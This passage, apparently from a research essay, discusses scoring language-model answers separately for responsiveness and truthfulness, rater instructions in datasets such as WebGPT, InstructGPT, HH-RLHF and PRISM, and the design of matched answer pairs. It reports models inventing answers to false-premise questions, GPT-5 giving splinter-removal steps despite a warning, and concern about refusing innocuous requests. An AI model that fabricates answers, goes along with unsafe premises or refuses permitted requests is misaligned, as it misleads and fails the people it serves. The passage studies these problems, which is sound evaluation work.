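Only TruthfulQA distinguishes all five. Under SimpleQA's original definition, the false construction date is no worse than an abstention, because it does not contradict the date the Wall fell.

### Support and truth

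Checking facts takes time, so some schemes ask whether a source supports an answer instead of whether the answer is true. GopherCite, a system from DeepMind, answered each question with a claim and a quotation from a web page. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, asked raters two questions about each answer:

- Is it plausible? A plausible answer is a reasonable reply in a conversation, neither off-topic nor incoherent.
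- Is it supported? The quotation has to be enough to convince the rater that the whole answer is true.

An answer can pass either test and fail the other. When asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside, GopherCite replied that they are the only fruit that does. Its quotation supported this claim, but the answer was not plausible because it didn't explain why.

An answer can also be both plausible and supported by its quoted evidence and still be false. Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite replied "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. When Menick and colleagues had raters grade one set of answers to TruthfulQA's questions, the raters found 59.3% both plausible and supported, but only 22.2% both truthful and informative. Almost all the answers (96.9%) were informative, so the second figure was low because most answers were not truthful.

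The raters' comments suggest that they knew claims such as Red Bull giving people wings were not literally true. The format also made some true answers difficult to give. A system that has to quote a source may not find a suitable quotation, because few web pages state that Red Bull does not make people grow wings.

At its ninth conference, TREC deliberately accepted answers that the cited article supported "even if document is wrong". This rule is reasonable for testing whether a system can find information in a set of articles, but it allows false answers to pass.

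### A scoring procedure

These schemes suggest a way to score model answers in five steps:

1. Before reading any answers, write out what the question asks, how precise the answer needs to be and what the question takes for granted.
2. Divide the question into parts and mark which parts the answer addresses, rightly or wrongly.
3. Split the answer into claims, each written as a full sentence that is true or false by itself.
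4. Check each claim against reliable sources and mark it true, false or unresolved.
5. Calculate a score for each quality without using either score to adjust the other.

The second step resembles a method that TREC used for open-ended questions. Voorhees describes how assessors listed "nuggets", pieces of information small enough that they could decide whether a response contained each one. They marked some nuggets as vital and treated the rest as welcome but unnecessary. A grader can likewise mark which parts of a question are vital, so that an answer does not lose marks for leaving out something the person did not need.

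The simplest scores are proportions:

$$\text{responsiveness} = \frac{\text{parts addressed}}{\text{parts asked}} \qquad \text{truthfulness} = \frac{\text{true claims}}{\text{true claims} + \text{false claims}}$$

Suppose someone asks, "When did the Berlin Wall fall, and how long had it stood?" A model replies, "It fell on 9 November 1989, after standing for 38 years. East Germany began building it in August 1961."

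| Claim | Part of the question addressed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The Wall fell on 9 November 1989. | When it fell | True |
| The Wall had stood for 38 years. | How long it had stood | False |
| East Germany began building the Wall in August 1961. | None | True |

The answer addresses both parts, so its responsiveness is 2/2. Two of its three claims are true, so its truthfulness is 2/3. Changing 38 years to 28 would raise truthfulness to 3/3 and leave responsiveness unchanged.

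A proportion can reward padding. If the model added seven more true facts about Berlin, truthfulness would rise from 2/3 to 9/10 even though the error remained. Reporting the number of false claims alongside the proportion is therefore safer.

Ideally, some people would score responsiveness and others truthfulness. Someone can mark which parts of a question an answer addresses without knowing the right answer, just as TREC's assessors did not need to know whether ice helps a burn.

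The fact-checker also needs testing, especially if it is a language model. In *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026) gave models assumptions from questions about cancer and asked whether each was true. Without web search, Gemini 3 Flash rejected 93% of the false assumptions but accepted only 33% of the true ones. Web search did not help it recognize the true ones. With web search, it accepted 76% of true assumptions about simpler facts. This checker would mark many true answers as false, and a test containing only false claims would not reveal the problem.

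### Abstentions and incomplete answers

"I don't know" addresses no part of the Berlin Wall question, so its responsiveness is zero. It also makes no claim about the Wall, so its truthfulness is 0/0, which is undefined and best recorded as "no claims". TruthfulQA instead gives abstentions full marks for truth, so a model that answers "No comment" to everything counts as perfectly truthful, as Lin and colleagues acknowledge.

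Some questions have no available answer, such as who won the 2032 presidential election. TruthfulQA gives "I have no comment" full marks for informativeness on this question, because there is nothing to report. The procedure can be stricter if its first step records that the election has not happened yet. An answer that points this out is then responsive, but a bare refusal is not.

Graders have not agreed on how to treat partial answers. Suppose someone asks for the names of Barack Obama's children and a model replies "Malia", leaving out Sasha. This counts as "not attempted" under Wei and colleagues' definition, because the answer is incomplete but contradicts nothing. But when they had a person answer 1,000 of their questions as a check, they marked answers wrong for giving only the year when the question asked for the month and year. *SimpleVQA* lists "Malia" as incorrect, and the *Cortex*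 grader would too. With two scores, "Malia" gets 1/2 for responsiveness because it addresses one of two parts, and 1/1 for truthfulness because its only claim is true.

Imprecise answers are harder to score. *SimpleVQA* treats "approximately 3500 meters" as not attempted when the reference answer is 3,518. A grader could instead give half credit for any part of the question that an answer addresses too loosely, such as answering "in the late 1980s" when someone needs an exact date. Half is an arbitrary amount, so the grader should set it before reading the answers, as Lin and colleagues did with their labels.

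True but misleading answers need an extra line in the list of claims. In the earlier example, where the answer lists a drug's milder side effects but omits liver damage, the grader can add the implied claim that the drug has no serious side effects and mark it false. The grader should keep this claim separate from the stated ones because people are more likely to disagree about what an answer implies. The omission may also make the answer less responsive if the question was about all the serious risks. Menick and colleagues give a similar example in which an answer cites one study without mentioning that several others failed to replicate it.

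### False-premise questions

In *CREPE*, Yu, Min and colleagues (2022) studied about 8,400 questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. About 25% of the questions assumed something false. In their dataset, the best response to such a question corrects the assumption.

One person asked, "How exactly is current stored in power plants?" The top comment explained that power plants do not store current and that the grid has to balance supply with demand. Three possible replies would score as follows, with the question's assumption included as a claim if the reply accepts it:

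| Reply | Responsiveness | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|
| "Power plants don't store current. The grid balances supply with demand." | 1/1 | 2/2 |
| "They keep it in underground tanks." | 1/1 | 0/2 |
| "I don't know." | 0/1 | No claims |

Some tests do not distinguish correcting a question's false premise from declining to answer. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) counts either response as appropriate. The small on-device model it examined invented an answer to 69% of 110 false-premise questions. The model refused only 0.7% of ordinary questions, so it was not cautious in general.

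An answer can also correct an assumption and then go along with it. *MedRedFlag* (Sambara, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,103 medical questions from Reddit where a clinician had corrected something the patient assumed. It scores separately whether each model's answer addresses the false or unsafe assumption and whether the answer still goes along with it. One patient, a 67-year-old woman with diabetes and a red, injured toe, asked how to remove a splinter. GPT-5 addressed the unsafe assumption by warning her not to remove the splinter herself if the toe was red, but then went along with the assumption by giving her instructions for doing so.

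A single score would lose that information. The grader in *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) gives 1 to an answer that challenges a false assumption and 0 to one that accepts it, but it has no grade for an answer that does both. Arena describes a test with a middle grade for models that identify some problems but still engage with the premise.

The splinter case also shows that whether an answer is responsive depends on what the question is taken to be. Instructions for removing a splinter are responsive, and may even be accurate, if the question is how to remove one, but they are a dangerous distraction if the question is what this patient should do about her toe. Sambara and colleagues had physicians write a specific condition for each case, such as "Does the response describe splinter removal?"

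It is not always clear what a question assumes. Another person in *CREPE* asked how executives can sit on the boards of several large companies, and the top comment replied that boards meet only occasionally. The person may have assumed that board membership is a full-time job, or may just have wanted to know how the arrangement works. *CREPE* also uses upvotes to identify comments that are likely to be correct. This was a practical way to build a large dataset, but upvotes record what people preferred, so a study of whether people prefer true answers would need an independent check of truth.

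A model's accuracy also depends on how firmly a question states its assumption. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026), one version of OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B was accurate on 79% of false claims at the lowest level of presupposition and 30% at the highest. Graders comparing two models should therefore use the same wording for both.

Tests also need questions whose assumptions are true. In *Cancer-Myth*, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that no leading model they tested, including GPT-5, corrected more than 43% of the false assumptions in a set of questions about cancer. Better prompts raised the rate to 80%, but the models then wrongly flagged 41% of the questions that had no false assumptions. Wang and colleagues saw the same trade-off across several datasets, including *CREPE*. They labelled 100 questions from real chatbot conversations and found that about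 13% had false assumptions. When they weighted their results to match that share, asking the model the question directly worked better than any method designed to catch false assumptions.

### Questions with no agreed answer

SimpleQA was meant to exclude disputed questions, but some remained. For example, reputable websites gave different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the US Naval Reserve. A grader who cannot resolve such a conflict should mark the claim as unresolved and leave it out of the truthfulness score.

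Questions of judgment need similar treatment. Suppose someone asks who deserves the most credit for the fall of the Berlin Wall, and a model replies, "Mikhail Gorbachev, because he did not send Soviet troops to stop it." The answer is responsive and the claim about troops is true, but the claim about credit is a judgment that no reference book can settle. If the model had said that all historians give Gorbachev the most credit, it would have made a false factual claim. Menick and colleagues warn about answers like this, which present one side of a dispute as settled.

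TruthfulQA gives subjective answers 0.5 for truth, which is just enough to count as truthful. Leaving subjective claims out of the score avoids that arbitrary choice, but an answer that is entirely opinion then has no truthfulness score. The number of unresolved claims should appear next to the score so that readers can see how much of the answer nobody could check.

### Where the scores depend on each other

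Two answers can receive the same score even when one is much more useful to the person who asked. These replies to "When did the Berlin Wall fall?" are an example.

- "It fell on 9 November 1989. East Germany began building it in August 1951."
- "It fell on 9 November 1987. East Germany began building it in August 1961."

Both replies address the question, and each contains one true claim and one false one, so both score 1/1 for responsiveness and 1/2 for truthfulness. But only the reply with the 1989 date tells the person what they wanted to know. Graders who use a single label also disagree about errors in information the question didn't ask for. The 1989 reply is correct by Wei and colleagues' definition, but the *Cortex* grader would call it incorrect because it adds a false claim.

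The solution is to report truthfulness separately for claims that answer the question and for other claims. The 1989 reply then scores 1/1 on the claim that answers the question and 0/1 on the other, and the 1987 reply scores the reverse. This makes the scores more useful but less independent, because the grader has to know the question to sort the claims. The health misinformation track had a similar dependence. Clarke and colleagues treated a page that neither supported a treatment nor advised against it as neither correct nor incorrect, even if it contained factual errors.

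Very short answers may have no truth value until someone reads them together with the question. Suppose the question is "Where is the Taj Mahal?" and the answer is "Atlantic City". The answer is responsive but false if it refers to the mausoleum, and accurate but unresponsive if it refers to the casino of that name that once operated in Atlantic City. The grader therefore has to choose an interpretation before giving either score, and should write it down.

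## What raters are asked to judge and what they say they value

Independent scores can show which of two answers is true and which addresses the question. To interpret a rater's choice between them, a researcher also needs to know what the rater was trying to judge. Some developers tell raters to put truth first, some tell them to put helpfulness first, and others let the rater decide. Identical labels in a dataset may therefore record different judgments.

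### Instructions behind widely used labels

Chiang and colleagues gave Chatbot Arena's users no definition of a "better" answer. Users can look up facts before they vote but do not have to.

The instructions for WebGPT, an OpenAI system that searched the web and wrote answers with references, were far more detailed. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, had raters compare two answers to the same question. For each answer, raters judged how trustworthy the references were, then marked how much support each claim had and how relevant it was to the question. Finally, they chose the more useful answer overall. A comparison took about 10 minutes on average. The instructions suggested five criteria for the final choice, with the most important first:

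1. Whether the answer contains unsupported information.
2. Whether it answers the core question.
3. Whether it offers other helpful information.
4. Whether it is coherent and cites its sources correctly.
5. How much irrelevant information it contains.

This order puts something close to truth ahead of responsiveness. But a claim counted as supported if a reliable reference backed it or if it was common knowledge, and such a claim can still be false. Nakano and colleagues did not require raters to do their own research, because they thought this would be difficult and subjective. They trained only on the overall choice. For most of the project, raters could skip the earlier steps on 90% of tasks, so many labels may have no separate record of support or relevance.

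For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI told raters to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness when labelling training data, but to reverse that order in the final evaluations. The researchers were interested in training a model to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in some cases, but worried that it might refuse innocuous requests.

The instructions for the final evaluations define each quality. A helpful answer follows the user's intention, which includes answering the question the user meant to ask. A truthful answer is accurate and does not mislead. If someone asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, for example, the answer should reject the premise instead of replying that the reason is unclear. Raters were to prefer the more helpful answer only if it met three conditions:

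- It is much more helpful than the other answer.
- It is only slightly less truthful or harmless.
- The task is not in a high-stakes area such as medicine or law.

In the earlier choice between the false date 1987 and the true remark about 1961, a rater told to put helpfulness first could reasonably choose 1987 because it at least addresses when the Wall fell. Another might think that a wrong date helps no one. A rater told to put truthfulness first should choose the remark about 1961, unless they consider a two-year error only slightly untruthful. InstructGPT's reward model was therefore trained on labels that could favour 1987, while the people who evaluated the finished model had instructions that favoured the remark about 1961.

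Later OpenAI publications gave less detail. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers set values for their models, found no mention of priorities between objectives in OpenAI's GPT-4 paper or its follow-up work.

Raters for Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset judged helpfulness and honesty in a single question. They chatted with a model, saw two possible replies at each turn and chose the "more helpful and honest" one. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, largely let raters use their own intuitions about what was helpful.

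A linked page of more detailed instructions did give an order of priority, through examples. In one, a user asks how much it costs to fly from Dallas to Atlanta. A reply that quotes $317 is "a terrible response", because the model has no access to the price. A reply that just says the model cannot search the internet is good, but a better one also gives a rough estimate of a few hundred dollars. This fits the idea that truth is a precondition, since both honest replies rank above the invented one and are then ranked by helpfulness.

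Raters did not always follow this guidance. The detailed instructions asked them to check specific factual claims, but Bai and colleagues did not expect them to do much checking, and raters often preferred replies containing web addresses that did not work. The reward model trained on their choices also scored a polished but inaccurate explanation of US presidential elections well above a reply that admitted ignorance. That example is weaker evidence about the raters, because researchers wrote both replies and the reward model had been trained only on replies written by models.

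In two later datasets, people rated truth and helpfulness separately, though in different ways. For *HelpSteer2* (2024), a dataset from Nvidia, raters scored each answer from 0 to 4 for helpfulness and, separately, for correctness. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) describes the design of PRISM, a dataset from late 2023. Before seeing any answers, PRISM participants rated how important factuality, helpfulness and other qualities were to them in general. They then held up to seven conversations. In each one, up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant gave every answer a single score from 1 to 100.

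| Dataset | What raters judge | Priority | Checking facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | Support and relevance of claims, then overall usefulness | Support first, then answering the question | References provided; no independent research required |
| InstructGPT, training | Helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness in one ranking | Helpfulness first | No rule in the printed instructions |
| InstructGPT, final evaluation | The same three qualities in one ranking | Truthfulness and harmlessness first, with an exception | No rule in the printed instructions |
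| HH-RLHF | One choice of the "more helpful and honest" reply | Mostly left to the rater; detailed examples put honesty first | Detailed instructions ask for it |
| HelpSteer2 | Separate scores for helpfulness and correctness | None between the two scores | Raters can mark facts they could not verify |
| PRISM | One score for each answer | Left to the participant | Chen and colleagues describe no rule |
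| Chatbot Arena | One vote for the better answer | Left to the user | Left to the user |

### When correctness and helpfulness ratings agree

Scoring answers separately for correctness and helpfulness may show whether raters value truth. For the first *HelpSteer* (2023) dataset, about 200 raters in the US scored answers for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. If answers that score well for correctness also score well for helpfulness, one explanation is that raters consider false answers less helpful.

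Another explanation is that raters do not distinguish the two qualities. They may form a general impression of an answer and score it similarly on every quality, which psychologists call a halo effect. A fluent answer might then get high marks for correctness from someone who has not checked any of its claims.

The wording of the HelpSteer2 scales makes it harder to decide between these explanations, because the correctness scale also covers completeness. To get full marks for correctness, an answer must contain nothing false, leave out no necessary details and fully complete the task. The four answers about the Berlin Wall would probably score as follows:

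| Answer | Helpfulness | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 | High | High |
| 1987 | High or low, depending on whether the rater thinks a wrong date can help | Low |
| 1961 | Low | Low, because it leaves out the date the question asked for |
| 1951 | Low | Low |

Three of the four answers get the same score from a rater who values truth as from one who does not. Only the score for 1987, the direct but false answer, can distinguish the two raters.

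An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose that a rater ignores truth completely when scoring helpfulness. Of 100 answers, 70 are direct and true, 20 do not address the question and 10 are direct but false. The rater gives the first group 4 for both qualities and the second group 0 for both. The false answers get 4 for helpfulness but 0 for correctness. The correlation between the two sets of scores, which would be 1 if they matched perfectly and 0 if they were unrelated, is then

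$$\frac{0.70 - 0.80 \times 0.70}{\sqrt{0.80 \times 0.20}\,\sqrt{0.70 \times 0.30}} \approx 0.76$$

Here 0.80 is the share of answers with high helpfulness scores. The share with high correctness scores and the share with high scores for both are each 0.70. If the rater instead gave the 10 false answers 0 for helpfulness, the correlation would be 1. The correlation of 0.76 comes from a rater who ignores correctness when judging helpfulness, so a correlation that high is not strong evidence that raters care about correctness.

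Differences between models can also raise the correlation between accuracy and completeness scores. A stronger model may write answers that are both more accurate and more complete, so the two scores would rise together even if raters distinguished the qualities perfectly.

It would be more informative to look only at answers that an independent check has found to be direct but false. High scores for both helpfulness and correctness would suggest that raters missed the error. A high score for helpfulness and a low one for correctness would suggest that they noticed the error but still found the answer useful. Raters who value truth would probably give low scores for both, although a bad general impression could also produce low scores.

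HelpSteer2 raters can also mark themselves as unsure when they can't verify key facts. If a halo effect explains the agreement between the two scores, the scores should match more closely on answers where raters were unsure, because those raters had less to go on besides their general impression.

### What people say they want

Surveys ask people directly what they value, which avoids having to infer it from their choices. PRISM's participants rated the importance of several qualities in an AI model from 0 to 100. Among the 1,396 participants whose ratings Chen and colleagues analysed, the averages were 89.6 for helpful and relevant answers, 88.7 for factual and informative ones, 86.8 for fluency, 80.5 for safety and 69.8 for creativity.

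The 0.9-point difference between factuality and helpfulness is tiny compared with the variation in individual ratings, which had standard deviations of about 16 points for factuality and 14 for helpfulness. Participants also did not have to choose between the two, since they could rate both 100. Someone who did so might still prefer a false answer to an irrelevant one, or the reverse.

The wording also makes it unclear whether people who rated "factual and informative" answers as important wanted truth, useful content or both. An answer can be factual without being informative, as "I have no comment" usually is under TruthfulQA's scoring. Similarly, "helpful and relevant" covers more than responsiveness, because many people would not call a false answer helpful.

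PRISM also asked participants to imagine instructing an AI model and to describe in two to five sentences how it should behave. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) sorted 1,500 of these descriptions by the values they mentioned. Truthfulness was the most common, with 49% of people asking for it. The next category, friendliness and support, reached 23%, and usefulness reached 22%.

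People meant different things by truth. Most of those who asked for it simply used words such as "factual" or "accurate", but others were more specific:

- Some wanted evidence from all sides so that they could make up their own minds.
- Some wanted reliable sources or the consensus of experts.
- A smaller group mentioned science, peer review or fact-checking.
- Some wanted facts that were unpopular or that they thought "political correctness" might hide.

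These differences hardly matter for a question about the date the Berlin Wall fell, but they could matter for one about who deserves the most credit for its fall. One person might prefer an answer that sets out several views, while another might want the view most historians hold. If a developer tells both to choose the more truthful answer, they may choose differently without either making a mistake.

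Many people also wanted models to admit when they were unsure, and some explicitly asked for "I don't know" instead of a direct answer that was made up.

The 51% of participants who did not mention truth may still care about it, since participants wrote only about 40 words on average and probably mentioned whatever came to mind first. The 49% figure also does not show that people value truth more than responsiveness, because responsiveness had no category of its own. Few people would think to ask a model to answer their question, because they would take that for granted.

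The figure also depends on who does the sorting. When a second person independently sorted 10% of the descriptions, agreement across all categories was 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. In *Beyond Preferences*, Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026) instead searched PRISM's descriptions for keywords and found words related to factuality in only 33.1% of them.

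### Reasons for particular choices

People's general priorities may change when they judge real answers. After each PRISM conversation, participants scored how important each quality had been in choosing the opening answer they rated highest. Factuality averaged 79.4, while helpfulness and fluency both averaged 82.6. In the survey before the conversations, factuality had scored slightly higher than fluency.

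Participants may still have cared about truth as much as they had claimed, because accuracy gives no basis for choosing between two equally accurate answers, or between two recipes. Chen and colleagues also examined which features of answers earned higher scores, and found that the match with people's stated priorities depended on how the researchers measured each quality.

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale fact-checked a random sample of 50 PRISM conversations, spending up to 30 minutes on each claim. Most of the conversations were about recommendations, feelings or general political and moral questions. Only 12 answers contained factual claims, and nine of these had at least one error. Many of the errors were plausible, such as slightly wrong numbers or invented book titles attributed to real authors.

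In two cases, the user chose the answer with the most mistakes. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale suggest that choices like these could make models less truthful, even though truthfulness is what people request most often. Two cases are too few to show how often this happens, and users were not always aware of the errors. The error rate of nine in 12 is also very uncertain, because with such a small sample the true rate for such answers could plausibly be anywhere from about 47% to 91%. The models also date from 2023.

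What users already knew or believed also affected their reactions. One user, an expert on Italian comics, questioned a model until it made something up. Another asked whether COVID vaccines were safe and dismissed the accurate replies as propaganda. The second user may well have valued truth but did not recognize the replies as truthful.

Raters' written reasons can reveal motives that their choices alone would not. In an example that Bell and colleagues take from HelpSteer2, a user writes, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" Both answers ask what this means, and the rater prefers the longer one, explaining that the other seemed snarky and dismissive. Someone who saw only the choice might guess that the rater liked the extra detail.

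Bell and colleagues compared such explanations with the PRISM descriptions:

| Theme | HelpSteer2 reasons | PRISM descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | 25.1% | 33.1% |
| Direct | 14.2% | 8.3% |
| Tone | 3.6% | 25.5% |

When people explained a particular choice, they mentioned directness, the theme closest to responsiveness, more often and factuality less often. This fits the idea that people notice whether an answer addresses the question only when they have an answer to read. But the two datasets involve different people and different tasks, and keyword counts can miss or misrepresent what someone meant.

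Raters' explanations may also reflect their instructions. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) used a language model to classify the factors raters mentioned in their reasons. Factors close to HelpSteer's qualities were the most common, at 90.1%, compared with 5.9% for style and 1.4% for similarity to the prompt. The paper presents this as a sign that its guidance to focus on substance worked. Raters given that guidance might also have been reluctant to admit that style influenced them, or might not have noticed.

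### Writing the instructions

A single question is quick to answer, but asking which reply is "more helpful and honest" doesn't tell raters how to choose when one reply is more helpful and the other is more honest. Two questions avoid this problem if one covers only responsiveness and the other only truthfulness. Completeness belongs with responsiveness, although HelpSteer2 doesn't group them this way. A third question about overall preference lets researchers compare that preference with the other two answers.

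Detailed questions may also make labels more consistent. WebGPT's raters agreed with researchers 74% of the time, compared with about 63% for HH-RLHF. The comparison is only suggestive, because WebGPT's raters also had references and were mostly university graduates, and Nakano and colleagues counted half an agreement when one person marked a tie and the other preferred an answer.

Asking raters extra questions takes time and may not improve a reward model. Nakano and colleagues trained theirs to predict some of the additional ratings as well, but this did not significantly improve its accuracy in predicting overall preferences. That result is not evidence against using separate questions to explain those preferences.

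The order of the questions matters if the first judgment influences the second. To compare WebGPT's answers with popular answers from Reddit, Nakano and colleagues hired new raters and gave them much shorter instructions. Raters first judged which answer was more accurate, and had to use a search engine to check any claim that was not obvious to them. Later, they chose which answer was more helpful overall.

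Asking about accuracy first suits a developer who wants well-informed labels. Chiang and colleagues found that Arena users agreed 73% to 83% of the time with experts who had carefully checked the facts, and attributed much of the remaining disagreement to users' mistakes and missed errors. A researcher who wants to know what people choose without prompting should ask for the preference first, because a question about accuracy may lead them to check claims they would otherwise have accepted. Giving half the raters each order would show how much the order matters. PRISM's survey similarly randomised the order of the qualities for each participant.

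A tie-break rule specifies how raters should choose when truthfulness and responsiveness conflict. Such rules are difficult to write. InstructGPT's rule for the final evaluations still left raters to decide what "slightly less truthful" meant. Examples such as the flight to Atlanta can make a rule clearer, although HH-RLHF's raters did not always follow theirs.

If the instructions tell raters always to choose the true answer, their choices show how well they can recognise it and follow the rule, not how much they value truth. Researchers studying what raters value should therefore leave out such a rule, even though developers who have already decided which quality takes priority need one.

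Raters also need a way to report that they cannot tell which answer is true. Many datasets do not separate this from judging two answers equally good. Arena offers unsure users the buttons "tie" and "both are bad". Bai and colleagues asked HH-RLHF raters to choose a button near the middle of the scale if two replies were equally helpful or unhelpful, and then left out the weakest preferences. HelpSteer2 comes closest to a "cannot tell" option by letting raters mark correctness as unverified.

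The distinction affects training. Ouyang and colleagues discarded ties, but Nakano and colleagues treated each one as a 50% chance that either answer was better. With the usual loss for reward models, a tie then costs the average of the losses for the two possible choices. If the reward model scores one answer two points above the other, that average is

$$\frac{0.13 + 2.13}{2} = 1.13$$

If the reward model gives both answers the same score, the loss is only 0.69, so training on ties pulls the two scores together. This is reasonable when the answers are equally good. But if the rater chose "tie" because they could not tell which answer was true and which was false, the reward model learns to give the true and false answers similar scores.

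Recording "cannot tell" separately lets developers exclude those pairs or send them to someone with more expertise. It will not catch errors that raters are confident about, since a rater who is sure the Berlin Wall fell in 1987 has no reason to choose "cannot tell".

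## Building answer pairs that set responsiveness against truth

Raters best reveal how they weigh responsiveness against truth when they choose between a false answer to the question and a true answer to a different question. Existing datasets may contain few such pairs, and the answers in those pairs often also differ in length, tone and format. Researchers can instead write the answers themselves, varying responsiveness and truth separately, and choose which raters to tell about the errors.

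### Writing the four answers

Each question needs all four types of answer, matched as closely as possible in everything else. The answers about the Berlin Wall used so far would not do. "On 9 November 1989" has four words and "East Germany began building the Wall in August 1961" has nine, so a rater who likes full sentences might choose the second for that reason alone. This set is better matched:

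| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| **Responsive** | "The Berlin Wall fell in November 1989." | "The Berlin Wall fell in November 1987." |
| **Unresponsive** | "The Berlin Wall went up in August 1961." | "The Berlin Wall went up in August 1951." |

The true and false versions now differ by a single digit. Longer answers also need similar formatting and the same level of confidence, so if one answer contains "probably", the other three should too.

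The false answers should vary in how wrong they are. For a question about when the Berlin Wall fell, a researcher could use October 1989, November 1987 and November 1969, and analyse each error separately.

Someone then has to check every answer. For the chat section of *RM-Bench* (2024), a test of reward models, researchers had GPT-4o write answers to 519 prompts and then insert factual errors. They dropped a prompt if the original answer contained a mistake or the altered answer did not contain one, which left 183 prompts. At that rate, a study that needs 100 prompts would need to start with nearly 300.

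*RM-Bench* can also be used to test whether style matters. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) explains that each right and wrong answer comes in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with headings or other formatting. Pairing every style of right answer with every style of wrong one gives nine pairs, three of which match in style.

### Flaws that spoil the pairs

An error can make an answer look odd, so that a rater rejects it without knowing the facts. The multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA had a similar problem. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) reported that a simple decision tree could choose the right option 79.6% of the time with the question hidden. In response, *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* introduced a two-option version in which the false answers were picked by hand to resemble the true ones in format and length.

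According to *Judging by the cover*, a basic statistical model can still distinguish true from false answers in two-option TruthfulQA using six features of the text, including length, hedging and whether the answer opens with a negation. Researchers can run the same check on their own pairs before showing them to anyone.

Corrections cause a different problem because they are often longer than the mistakes they correct. If the question is how power plants store current, "They keep it in underground tanks" is a short false answer, while a good correction has to explain that they don't store it. A rater who prefers the correction may just like the extra detail. The false answer therefore needs an equally long explanation, or the correction needs to be shorter.

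Using a language model to rewrite answers does not remove the problem. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, found that GPT-4o nearly always fixed typos, whatever quality they had asked it to change. Comparing an original with its rewrite would then measure the effect of the typos as well. Their solution is to rewrite twice. Applied to truth, the steps would be:

1. Start with a true answer, $y$.
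2. Ask the model to make it false and change nothing else, which gives $f$.
3. Ask the model to make $f$ true again, which gives $t$.
4. Compare $t$ with $f$, and discard $y$.

The model has edited both remaining answers, so any side effect that occurs in both directions cancels out when they are compared. This works if the side effects are the same on average in each direction and do not alter the effect of truth itself. The first condition may fail here, since a model might add an explanation when it corrects an error but not when it inserts one. The facts in $t$ also need checking, because the model may not restore the original claim.

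Finally, the unresponsive answers may be unrealistic. Hosking and colleagues used answers written for other prompts. These can help check whether raters are paying attention, but raters may treat a completely unrelated answer differently from one that narrowly misses the question. "The Berlin Wall went up in August 1961" is more plausible because it answers a closely related question.

In *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023) used neighbouring questions to build part of LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs for testing language models as judges. They searched a dataset for an instruction similar to the original but different enough to need a different answer, and used the answer to that instruction as the worse answer in the pair. They also asked GPT-4 directly for answers that looked good but were unhelpful or wrong. Most of its answers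 were either correct or obviously incorrect.

Experts agreed on the better answer in 94% of LLMBar's pairs. But Zeng and colleagues wanted to mislead the judges, so for many pairs they used a stronger writer for the unresponsive answer than for the responsive one. An experiment on what raters value should use the same writer for both.

### Telling one group which claims are false

Even perfectly matched pairs cannot show whether a rater who chose "November 1987" knew that the date was wrong. To find out, researchers can randomly assign raters to two groups. One group sees only the answers, and the other sees the same answers with every claim labeled, for example, as "checked: true" or "checked: false".

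The second group's choices show how much raters value truth when they know where it lies. The difference between the groups shows how much the first group missed. Take the earlier rater who chose true answers 66% of the time. If similar raters choose them 90% of the time with the errors marked, and unnoticed errors lead to an even split, the detection rate $d$ is

$$d = \frac{0.66 - 0.50}{0.90 - 0.50} = 0.40$$

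If the marked group also chose true answers only 66% of the time, the raters would have noticed the errors unaided and cared less about them.

Marking also helps explain why raters penalise serious errors more. Unaided raters may reject November 1969 more often than October 1989 because the error is easier to spot or because it matters more to them. Raters in the marked group know about both errors, so any remaining difference reflects how much each error matters to them.

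These conclusions depend on raters believing the labels. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate, with different kinds of help from an AI fact-checker. On difficult sentences that the fact-checker had judged correctly, raters were right 71.3% of the time without help and 86% of the time when they saw its verdict and reasoning. Even with that help, they were wrong about one time in seven.

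Jain and colleagues warned their raters that the fact-checker could be wrong. Labels from human researchers, with a short quotation from a reliable source, might be more convincing. It is still worth asking raters after each choice which claims they think are false. Researchers should not simply exclude people who disbelieve the labels, because those left in the marked group might then differ from the unaided group in other ways.

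The two groups should also do the task at the same time and have similar experience. In Jain and colleagues' study, unaided raters' accuracy rose from 75.1% in the first round to 82.7% in the last, so detection rates can change with practice.

Labels can also put people off. Bar-Or Nirman, Weizman and Azaria (*Fool Me, Fool Me*, 2024) showed people two versions of the same ChatGPT answer, one unmarked and one with true facts in bold and false ones crossed out in grey. People preferred the unmarked version in 60% of 370 choices, and some said it looked neater. Both answers in a pair therefore need the same style of label. Colour may be a better choice than crossing out. Do, Ostrand and colleagues (*Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions*, 2024) compared several designs with 104 participants, who most liked phrases coloured by how factual they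 were.

### What people chose when they knew

Another experiment by Bar-Or Nirman and colleagues comes close to the marked condition. They told 71 people that one ChatGPT reply included a disclaimer that the model might lack information about a recent event, and that the other reply contained false information. People preferred the false reply in 247 of 355 choices (70%).

In a follow-up, 80 other people also had to say whether a sentence in the reply they had chosen was true or false. The share choosing the false reply barely changed, at 68%. Of the people who chose it, 85% judged the sentence correctly. If those who did not know guessed at random, about 70% knew the sentence was false, so ignorance probably does not explain most of the preference.

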